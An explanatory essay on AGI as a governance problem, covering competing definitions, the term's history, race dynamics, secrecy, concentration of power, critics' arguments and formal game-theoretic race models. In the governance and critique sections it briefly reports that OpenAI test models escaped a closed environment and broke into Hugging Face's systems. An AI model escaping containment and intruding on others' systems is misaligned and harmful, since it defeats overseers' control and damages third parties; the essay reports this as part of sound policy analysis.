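# The Pursuit of Artificial General Intelligence as a Governance Problem: Racing, Secrecy and Concentrated Power

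## What is claimed about the pursuit of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, unlike a program built for one job such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Several companies say their purpose is to build it. Much of the argument about this goal concerns how the companies and states pursuing it treat one another, what they keep secret, and who holds power as a result. Some argue that these effects would follow even if nobody ever built an AGI.

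### Definitions by work and by ability

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The test is performance at paid work, whatever method the system uses. To apply it, someone would have to list the kinds of paid work, compare machines with people at each, and see whether the machines do better at more than half.

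*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead counts an AI as AGI if its mental skills are at least as broad and as deep as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, the paper takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists based on a century of test results. The ten are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for a tenth of the score, and 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Newer models have since replaced both. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Because abilities can be this uneven, Hendrycks and colleagues caution against relying on the total score alone. A system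 could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia that made it useless for many purposes.

A system can meet one definition without meeting the other. One without lasting memory might still do most paid work, and so meet OpenAI's definition, if engineers built enough scaffolding around it. A system with every ability of a good graduate might not meet OpenAI's definition, because it could lack the trade knowledge or physical ability that much paid work requires. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out economic value because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

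*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on human psychological tests, levels of capability or how efficiently a system learns new skills. Economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that machines were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may not hold today. The disagreement between definitions is less likely to become outdated, because they measure different things and better models will not make them converge. Whoever sets the definition decides when a company may announce that AGI has arrived, and an announcement can move share prices, trigger regulation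 or, as in a former contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, change what business partners owe each other.

### From a warning in 1997 to a company goal

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about war, Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud was mainly worried about molecular manufacturing, meaning machines that could build weapons, and copies of themselves, out of individual molecules, but he argued that advanced AI could lead to the same dilemmas by itself. He defined artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can take a human's place in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. This definition includes both ability and work, whereas OpenAI's charter later defined AGI only by the work it can do,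 and Hendrycks and colleagues defined it only by ability.

The term spread from a later, separate coinage. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel says in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that around 2002 he wanted a title for a book, thought "Real AI" too controversial, and asked friends for something better. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but used it, and heard of Gubrud only years later. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the phrase appealed to computer scientists who were frustrated by what they saw as their field's narrowness.

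Companies took up AGI in the 2010s. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, says the term began as shorthand for machines that would rival and then surpass human intelligence, and later became part of the companies' marketing. OpenAI published its charter in April 2018. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines with real intelligence* (2018) summed up the plan as making machines smarter than people, which is a looser idea than outperforming them at most paid work. OpenAI came to use the looser idea too, writing in *Our vision for the future of AGI* of "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In 2019, its co-founders Brockman and Sutskever explained in *The OpenAI Mission* that a new legal structure would let OpenAI raise more capital for building AGI.

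On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Brockman presented this as a personal belief, saying "I think we're there", and left users to judge for themselves, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took as an admission that it had become a marketing term. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, reported that within days Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was also speaking of AGI's arrival. Reports differed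 even on how OpenAI defines AGI. Constantin gave the definition as systems generally smarter than humans, while Curi and colleagues gave it as AI that outperforms humans across most economically valuable work. The episode is good evidence of what industry leaders believed, or wanted others to believe, but it does little to settle whether Astra meets either definition.

### Competition, secrecy and power

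Gubrud's paper, written about a military context, already contained the three claims that people now make about the pursuit of AGI. OpenAI's charter also includes them, in a commercial context, as dangers to avoid or drawbacks to expect.

One claim is that the pursuit of AGI intensifies competition, making developers move faster or take more risk than they otherwise would. This is usually called race dynamics, in which each developer hurries because it expects its rivals to hurry. The pressure should be greatest if most of the reward goes to whoever arrives first. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did, and suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.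 *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement by OpenAI's chief executive, does not repeat the promise, though Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further.

Another claim is that the pursuit of AGI encourages secrecy. Developers may withhold their methods, their models' capabilities, their accidents or their plans from rivals, governments or the public. A company can keep a training method from competitors while showing it to a regulator. OpenAI expected in 2018 that "safety and security concerns" would lead it to publish less of its research. Such reasons make secrecy hard to judge from outside, because a company may withhold the same document to protect the public or to protect its lead.

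The remaining claim is that the pursuit of AGI concentrates power, giving a few people or organisations a growing share of economic, political or military control. OpenAI committed in its charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Altman's later statement describes a possible future in which power belongs to "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain). The AI Now Institute argues that power can concentrate without superintelligence, because building ever larger models takes data and compute (the computing capacity used to train and run them), and a handful of companies already controlled both.

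Racing, secrecy and concentrated power may reinforce one another. A developer that expects rivals to copy its work, or to attack it, has a reason to hide. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and other specialists in security and AI, Karl Mueller lists concealing AGI facilities among the ways a state might protect itself from attack. Rivals then have to guess what is hidden. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI, when states are unsure of each other's capabilities and may miscalculate. In 1997, Gubrud had similarly expected "fear of what a competitor may be doing in secret" and worst-case analyses to drive rearmament. A developer that assumes the worst spends more to keep up, which raises the cost of competing and leaves the race to the few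 who can afford it.

The circle can break at several points. Gubrud himself thought that the cost of a new technology falls steeply for those who come later, so countries unable to afford a crash programme might end up only slightly behind. If competitors drop out, the leader may have less reason to hurry. A company that needs investors and customers also has a motive to show what it has built, as OpenAI did in September. Kreps argues that a faster and more transparent race could be safer, because it would shorten the period of guesswork. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same volume, replies in effect that speed is the problem, because rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and the consequences grow as the systems become more powerful. Much depends on whether developers under such pressure would be open with one another.

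### What might be causing the effects

Even where an effect is real, the pursuit of AGI may not be the cause. Developers might act as they do because they believe AGI is near, because their models are becoming more capable, or because they are businesses in an expensive and fast-growing market.

| Effect | Belief that AGI is near | Actual gains in capability | Ordinary commercial incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
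| More intense competition | Developers hurry because they expect the winner to take most of the reward | A stronger model gives its owner an advantage that rivals must answer | Firms fight over customers, staff and investment |
| More secrecy | Developers hide how close they think they are | Developers withhold abilities that criminals or enemies could use | Firms guard trade secrets and avoid bad publicity |
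| More concentrated power | Investors and governments back the few projects they expect to succeed | Owners of the best models gain economic or military advantages | High fixed costs favour large firms |

The belief that a powerful technology is near can lead to a race or a war even when the technology does not exist. In 1997, Gubrud saw no race towards molecular manufacturing because no one was close, but he expected one to begin once the goal seemed to be about five years' effort away. Mueller similarly argues that a government may attack a rival it fears will soon be capable of a disarming first strike with AGI, even if such a strike is technically impossible.

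A model's capabilities can give a company reason to delay or restrict it, whatever the company believes about AGI. OpenAI judged that Astra might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, so it delayed the model for extra safety testing and, as Fried reported, reserved its most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

It matters which cause is strongest because each would produce a different pattern. If belief in AGI is the main cause, the effects should weaken when people lose faith in AGI and surge when someone credible announces it. Effects that come from capability should track what models can do, whatever anyone calls them. If commerce explains the pattern, other industries with high fixed costs and large prizes should show much the same one. In practice the causes are hard to separate, because the belief attracts investment, the investment buys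 compute, the compute produces better models, and the better models strengthen the belief.

### Why it is a governance problem

Engineers face a technical problem when an AI system does something its makers did not intend. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. A governance problem lies in incentives and institutions, and it can remain after engineers have solved the technical one. Altman's small handful of companies "using and controlling" superintelligence would pose a governance problem even with the technology fully under control. Gubrud's automated war machine is dangerous because it obeys its owners, who can send it into action "without delay or resistance". The questions for public debate in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* also concern governance: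 how to govern the systems, distribute their benefits fairly, and share access to them.

The two problems combine when competition leaves too little time for the engineering. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no company had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend) and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Curi and colleagues found that executives and researchers were increasingly convinced they could not safely slow down on their own, and were asking governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone. A developer in that position may know what caution requires and still not do it, because slowing down alone would put it at a disadvantage.

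People who see this predicament draw different conclusions from it. The AI Now Institute holds that the pursuit of AGI is itself harmful, because AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments" and is used to justify present harms whether or not it ever arrives. Brundage and Pachocki regard AGI as real, or nearly so, and see an unrestrained race towards it as the danger. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, holds that the United States has to win and cannot pause, because China will not pause. A more deflationary view is that large companies are competing over an expensive new technology, much as they always have, and that AGI is mostly their name for the contest.

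## The view that AGI does harm as a goal, reached or not

Some critics argue that companies do harm by aiming at AGI, whether or not they ever build it. The AI Now Institute made this argument in full in June 2025. Others came to similar conclusions by studying research methods, financial hype, the beliefs of AI's founders or OpenAI's inner workings. Some of these critics' claims hold only if AGI is a long way off.

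### How one goal displaces the rest

The AI Now Institute describes AGI as a goal that is both abstract and absolute. Nobody can say what the finished system would be, or how it would do what its makers promise. Yet a system able to solve almost any problem would justify almost any sacrifice, which makes ordinary goals seem less important. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, dismissed AI's harm to the climate by arguing that people would not coordinate well enough to solve climate change, so AGI offered the best chance of solving it. Earlier enthusiasts for technical fixes had to explain how the fix would work, but Schmidt did not, because AGI would supply the solution itself.

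Treating AGI as inevitable makes it look pointless for one company to refuse to build it, since another would do so anyway, and gives governments an excuse to leave the AI already in use alone. The institute says the United States went further under both Biden and Trump, using investment, executive power and a lack of regulation to push American firms ahead. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes a similar point about inevitability in an essay excerpted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, writing that once people accept that AGI is coming, "we stop asking whether it should be built".

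The claim that AGI is inevitable also helps companies raise money. A promise that AGI is close gives investors a reason to fund the next, larger model, which strengthens the few companies that already had the data and compute to build one.

Finally, authority shifts to the people who understand AI. If a general system is about to outdo the specialists in every field, the people who understand it start to look like experts on every field. The institute contrasts them with nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents who oppose facial recognition in classrooms. It also cites a paper in *Nature* which reported that an AI-driven laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials, and which two materials chemists then criticised for missing systematic errors. However, that laboratory was a specialised system, and the same dispute could have happened if nobody had been trying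 to build AGI. The institute accepts that the fight over who counts as an expert is about a decade old, but claims that AGI makes it harder to win.

### Six traps for researchers

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of AGI worsens six problems that AI research already had, which they call "traps". They make this argument in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML.

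Normalized Exclusion, which has the most to do with power, means leaving affected communities and other disciplines out of the choice of goals. For instance, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Two companies thus chose the test for a technology that OpenAI says should benefit all of humanity. Cost also excludes people. Even leading universities have a fraction of large companies' compute, which gives company researchers more say over what the field works on. This gap matters most for AGI because current attempts to build it depend on scale.

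Two other traps affect power less directly. Presuming Value-Neutrality means treating a political or ethical choice as purely technical. The paper's example is attempting to define "universal intelligence" without asking which abilities a society should value. If a choice looks technical, people tend to leave it to technicians. Illusion of Consensus means using a shared word as if everyone had the same goal in mind. Journalists and marketers do this when they repeat claims about AGI without asking what the speaker means. The public may then believe a system has met one goal when it has met another, while the developers settle the details.

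Goal Lottery, which bears on competition, occurs when incentives, circumstances or luck, rather than merit, lead a field to adopt a goal. For example, researchers chase high scores on popular benchmarks because those scores bring money and reputation, although they are a poor guide to how a model performs in real use. As a warning, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's models, for decades while industry invested in expert systems, which follow hand-written rules.

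The remaining traps mainly concern the quality of research. In the trap called Supercharging Bad Science, vague concepts and poorly designed experiments produce claims that nobody can refute. In one case, researchers took a model's ability to link objects with their visual surroundings as evidence of "imagination". Generality Debt means relying on a system's supposed generality to put off deciding what it should do. An engineer cannot test a product under standard operating conditions if its makers advertise it as able to act in any environment.

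None of the six traps is about secrecy as such. The paper objects that companies publicise their work without peer review, which concerns unchecked publication, not concealment. Its examples show that the traps exist, but it does not measure whether research aimed at AGI is worse than other AI research. It therefore leaves open how far the goal of AGI worsens the traps.

People often want AGI as a goal because it would unify the field, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues oppose that unity and would have researchers spread their compute over many specific goals. Defining AGI better would not remove this objection, though they do not rule out that it could help. They acknowledge attempts such as a 2023 proposal by Morris and colleagues for levels of AGI modelled on the levels of driving automation. They accept that a single shared goal may still be necessary in some cases, such as the climate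 crisis, but ask researchers not to start by assuming that one is needed.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart warned in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that sceptics may treat AGI as a more uniform idea than it is. An argument that works against OpenAI's economic definition may not apply to one based on human abilities.

### From uncertain futures to money and policy

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI attracts so much money because the goal is so unsettled. Ordinary hype is short-lived because investors soon find out whether the promised product works. In "deep hype", promoters promise to transform civilisation at no fixed date, so almost nobody can check the promise now. Nine uncertainties keep the promise open. Four are about the technology: what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money.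 The other five are about its consequences for governance, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

Because AGI is a vague goal, a company that promises it can appeal to investors in medicine, energy or defence and change its story later. A company that promises a better form of insulin has to deliver insulin, and will struggle to recover if it fails. Promoters make the imagined system feel real through what Belsunces Gonçalves calls "sociotechnical fictions", meaning forecasts, prototypes, white papers and public testimony that describe a future technology as if it were already on its way. The much bigger promise of AGI also became easier to believe after genuine results, such as OpenAI researchers' 2020 report that larger models performed better and the later success of ChatGPT. Venture capitalists, whose business is betting on companies that have no profits yet,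 supply the money and often encourage founders to overpromise.

The same uncertainty also influences governments. AGI seems close enough to call for haste and light regulation, but far enough away that nobody has to answer for a missed forecast. When military analysts compare it to nuclear weapons, its developers start to look like national assets. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) attribute two policies partly to such promises: Stargate, a huge data-centre project endorsed by President Trump, and a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that the House of Representatives passed in its 2025 funding bill. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that businesses can be built on the uncertainty itself. Altman, who sells AI, also has a venture called Worldcoin, which offers proof of identity and financial services as protection against the disruption AI brings.

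This account rests on what AGI's promoters have said, not on the decisions of investors or officials. It explains how a promise could raise money or change a policy, but doesn't show how often one did. It is also hard to refute, because it counts both hopes and fears as deep hype, whether the predicted dates are early or late. Some of those dates are now arriving, though. Shane Legg of DeepMind said in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and in 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said it could come as early as 2026. Brockman's welcome to the "AGI era" in September 2026 fits the theory rather well, because a predicted date had arrived and nobody had an agreed way to check the prediction.

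### Utopia, apocalypse and empire

The AI Now Institute argues that warnings that AI could wipe out humanity have the same effect as marketing, because they imply that the technology is, or soon will be, enormously powerful. The warnings also support the idea of an arms race by suggesting that such a dangerous technology must be kept out of China's hands, and the institute sees this reasoning behind increasingly strict export controls. They also narrow the political debate to whether AI should go faster or slower, which crowds out questions about how to develop it and what it does to society.

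Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, trace both the promises and the warnings about AGI to one set of beliefs. They call it TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements. The most important here are transhumanism, which aims to enhance or surpass human beings through technology, and longtermism, which gives overriding weight to the far future. In *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 conversation published by Truthdig, Torres explains why longtermists put AGI ahead of almost everything else. One estimate is that 10^58 people could live in the reachable universe. If so, cutting the risk of losing that future by one part in a billion billion would be worth 10^40 lives on average, far more than the roughly 1.3 billion people living in poverty today. Torres, once a longtermist,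 left the movement partly because of reading about how earlier utopian movements had become violent.

According to Torres, optimists and pessimists within these movements share this vision of the future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Gebru calls utopia and apocalypse "two sides of the same coin" and thinks that alternating between them has produced one rival company after another. Elon Musk helped fund DeepMind, which set out to build AGI. After Google bought it, he and others founded OpenAI as a safer alternative. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic, and in 2023 Musk signed a public letter calling for a pause in AI development while starting his own company, xAI.

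In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres also trace the drive for AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They say that people pursuing AGI build systems that "centralize power" while using the language of safety to avoid accountability. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, doubts that the label tells us anything. Even if the history is right, it cannot show what AGI companies do now. The story of the rival companies is better evidence of that, and it doesn't depend on the history or the label.

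Karen Hao, a journalist who has reported on OpenAI since before ChatGPT, compares AI companies to colonial empires. She told The Intercept that the two are alike in four ways. The companies take what is not theirs, such as the writing and photographs on which they train their models. They pay very little for essential labour, including data labelling by workers in Kenya. They shape what the public knows about AI, because they employ or fund most of the people who study it. And they claim a moral mission against an evil rival, which for OpenAI was once Google and for Silicon Valley is now China. AGI is central to the mission, and Hao says its meaning changes with the audience, from a wonderful digital assistant when Altman addresses consumers to a cure for cancer when he addresses Congress. She told Big Think that the sense of mission helped OpenAI convince its employees that the ends justified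 the means. Her first investigation of OpenAI, quoted by The Next Web (2020), found the company "obsessed with maintaining secrecy".

Hao's reporting on labour gives detailed evidence of harm, but less evidence that AGI is the cause. OpenAI hired Kenyan workers to help build a filter for violent and hateful text because it wanted to sell its models to the public. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, Hao says the workers suffered the same kinds of trauma as social media moderators, whose industry was not trying to build AGI. One of her environmental figures was also badly wrong. Her book said that a planned Google data centre in Chile could use more than 1,000 times as much water as the local population. The error came from a government document that gave the population's use in the wrong unit. The corrected claim is that the data centre could use more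 water than the population does.

### What depends on AGI being out of reach

The critics often supported their case with evidence that AGI was not close, mainly a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in March 2025. According to the AI Now Institute, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 84% said that the type of neural network behind large models was not enough for AGI. Hao seems to have had the same survey in mind when she told Scientific American that roughly 75% of experienced researchers not paid by the industry did not think we were on the path to AGI. Her claim goes further than the survey figures, because a researcher may doubt that scaling alone will be enough and still expect AGI to come from scaling combined with something new.

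The survey is now a poor guide to how close AGI is. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched a reasoning test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), on which people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard version, and 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The surveyed researchers may still be right that scaling alone is not enough, since the new models' gains could also come from other methods. One reasoning test also cannot settle whether a system is AGI, and the AI Now Institute's 2025 objection that such tests are poor proxies for promises like curing cancer still has force. But the institute's claim that current models are shallow, and that AGI serves to hide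 this, has become much harder to defend.

Several of the criticisms do not need AGI to be impossible, and some become more serious if it is not.

| Criticism | If AGI is far off or impossible | If AGI is within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Companies use AGI to excuse present costs | People bear the costs and never get the promised benefit | The benefit may be real, but those who bear the costs may not share in it |
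| Warnings of extinction distract from present harms | An imaginary danger takes attention from real ones | Two real dangers compete for attention |
| Talk of inevitability closes off debate | The public loses a say over large investments | The public loses a say over a far more important decision |
| Developers displace workers and specialists | Less qualified people take decisions | The systems may perform better, but the people affected still lose their say |
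| A few companies set the goal | They gain influence over research and investment | They may control AGI as well |

The computer scientist and author Cal Newport argues most directly that the pursuit can do harm even if it fails. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, but that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race to build one will care less about the damage they do on the way. His example is the break-in at Hugging Face by models that OpenAI was testing. He says OpenAI gave ordinary AI agents dangerous features, removed restrictions and put them in a poorly secured environment because it was desperate to do well on a hacking test that it saw as a milestone towards superintelligence. Newport allows that OpenAI may also have wanted a good score before selling shares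 to the public, but his sources at the AI companies persuaded him that belief in superintelligence was the stronger motive. One incident and unnamed sources are not enough to establish which motive was stronger. The break-in is also some evidence against the older claim that the models are shallow, because a shallow system would have been less likely to succeed.

Some critics no longer rely on the claim that AI is weak, and their argument gets stronger as models improve. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent. According to a commentary in Common Dreams, getting AI to follow human intentions is a real technical problem, but there is also the question of whose intentions it should follow, since a system that perfectly obeyed a dictator could still be a disaster for everyone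 else.

### Sincere warnings and useful systems

A warning can benefit the speaker and still be true, as when a company that sells smoke alarms warns about house fires. There is also good evidence that many people who warn about AI mean what they say. In the Truthdig conversation, Torres recalls that longtermists once struggled to interest leading researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in superintelligence, and Gebru remembers people in the field laughing at Musk's warnings. People who held these beliefs when they were unpopular are unlikely to have invented them to sell chatbots. Some people who repeat the warning also have nothing to sell. Another commentary in Common Dreams says AI companies have "monetized" the fear, yet it praises Senator Bernie Sanders, who ranks losing control of AI above job losses and surveillance.

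This reply answers the suggestion that companies use the language of safety as a pretext. It is weaker against the AI Now Institute's claim, which is about the effect of the warnings, whatever the speaker believes. But the institute has not measured that effect, and warnings can also work against the industry. The 2023 letter asked developers to stop, and Newport called for outside intervention after Anthropic employees said publicly that AI might kill billions of people. Gebru makes a better argument, that even a sincere warning can push other concerns aside. By her account, Hinton said on CNN that her worries about language models were minuscule compared with his. Whether that does harm depends on whether governments can deal with both kinds of danger at once, and nothing in principle prevents them from doing so.

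The other reply is that general systems have turned out to be useful. One model can write software, translate a letter and check a proof, without its maker building a separate system for each job. Even Newport says that millions of software developers use AI agents every day with few problems. This counts against the idea that generality is only a way of postponing decisions, although a hospital still has to find out whether a general model is safe for its own patients.

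In *Empire of AI*, Hao rejects the idea that people must give up their privacy, agency and worth to gain AI's broad benefits. She prefers specialised systems such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its developers a Nobel Prize. In *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI*, a TechCrunch interview, she points out that AlphaFold needed far less infrastructure than a large language model and no workers to filter toxic text. Her example shows that AI can do important work without enormous scale. But AlphaFold came from a company founded to build AGI, so the goal she criticises may have helped to attract the money and people behind it.

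## The view that racing for a real prize is dangerous

Many people who expect AGI to arrive and to be very valuable fear the race for that reason, including some who are taking part in it. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why companies that would all rather slow down find it so hard.

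The case that the race is dangerous rests largely on formal models like theirs. A modeller decides what each competitor wants, what it can do and how disasters happen, then works out what each would choose. This can show how competition affects a danger of a given size and which features of a race make it worse, but it cannot establish that AGI is dangerous, because the modeller assumes the danger from the start. Experimenters have begun to test whether real people behave as the models predict.

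### Cutting safety to improve the odds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early, widely cited model of a race to build the first powerful AI. It was first published as a report of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, then as a journal article in 2016. In the model, each of several teams has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causes a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

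Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team does not mind who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes slightly more likely to win, and slightly more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Teams keep cutting until the added risk offsets the better chance of winning. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium level of safety is μ/(en), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), two teams settle on safety of 0.5, a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams settle on 0.2, an 80% chance. The danger rises because a team in a crowded race will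 probably lose, so a risk that matters only if it wins has less effect on its choice, while cutting safety still improves its chance of winning by as much as it would with fewer teams.

The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When μ is large, skipping precautions rarely changes who wins, and the teams are more careful. When μ is close to 0, they take no precautions.

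Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. The following figures come from their formulas with μ = 2 and full enmity.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

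A team that does not know how capable it is prepares for an average race, but learning that it is weak gives it a reason to take more risk. When every team's capability is public, the leader knows how far ahead of the runner-up it is, and at full enmity it takes only as much safety as that lead allows. A leader ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1 and runs a 90% chance of disaster.

Neither pattern holds everywhere. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and μ of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when all capabilities are public. That is lower than the 78% when each team knows only its own capability, but higher than the 50% when no team knows any capability, including its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At enmity of 0.5 and μ of 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams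 take risks in that case and all five are unlikely to be weak.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to the case of complete ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers today can measure their own models and try their rivals' public ones, which moves them towards the more dangerous rows of the table. But Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race is very simple. Each team chooses its level of safety only once, so it cannot respond when a rival slows down.

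### Racing when the race is a losing bet

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) focus on how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while investing in safety delays AGI but reduces the chance of "doom", meaning an existential catastrophe. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

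They also find a critical market size above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet firms go on racing. In an account of the research by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers teach, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

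A much cruder model than theirs illustrates how this can happen. Each of n firms picks a speed share s, the fraction of its effort it puts into speed instead of safety. Its chance of winning is its speed share divided by the sum of all firms' speed shares. The chance of disaster equals the winner's s, so a winner that put 20% of its effort into speed has a 20% chance of causing one. The winner gains V if it avoids disaster, and otherwise every firm loses D, including those that lost the race.

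A firm that raises its s gets a better chance of winning, but any win is less likely to be safe, and disaster becomes more likely for everyone. Weighing these effects, and supposing that all the firms end up making the same choice, gives an equilibrium at

s = (n − 1)V / ((2n − 1)V + nD).

Each of the n firms has a 1/n chance of winning, and the winner gets V if there is no disaster. A disaster costs each firm D, whoever wins. Each firm's expected payoff is therefore (1 − s)V/n − sD. If a disaster costs a firm as much as a safe win would bring it, then D = V, and with two firms s = V/(3V + 2V), or 20%.

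| Number of firms racing | Chance of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff | What one of them would expect if it stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 20% | 0.20V | 0 |
| Three | 25% | 0 | −0.20V |
| Four | 27% | −0.09V | −0.25V |

When four firms race, each expects to lose 0.09V. But the fourth firm still joins, because it would expect to lose 0.25V by staying out: the other three would race anyway, with a 25% chance of a disaster that would hurt it too, and it would have no chance of winning the prize.

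The four firms would all gain from an agreement to go slowly. If each kept its speed share at 1%, each would expect about 0.24V. But a firm that broke the agreement and moved to 10% would expect about 0.61V, because it would probably win and the risk would still be modest. The agreement therefore needs to be enforced. The Harris School of Public Policy account uses the same logic to explain why AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions in the race: a rule that binds everyone removes some of the pressure to cut safety.

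In the illustration with four firms, the winner can still expect to gain about 0.45V, although each firm would be better off without the race. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, achieving AGI itself has a negative expected value above the critical size.

The illustration also leaves out the size of each firm's budget. The paper finds that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In an industry below the critical size, more resources can also make AGI safer, because firms have enough to spend on safety as well as speed. Above that size, they make a catastrophe more likely, presumably because the contest draws more of the money into speed. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the danger in a crowded industry but increase it in one with only a few firms.

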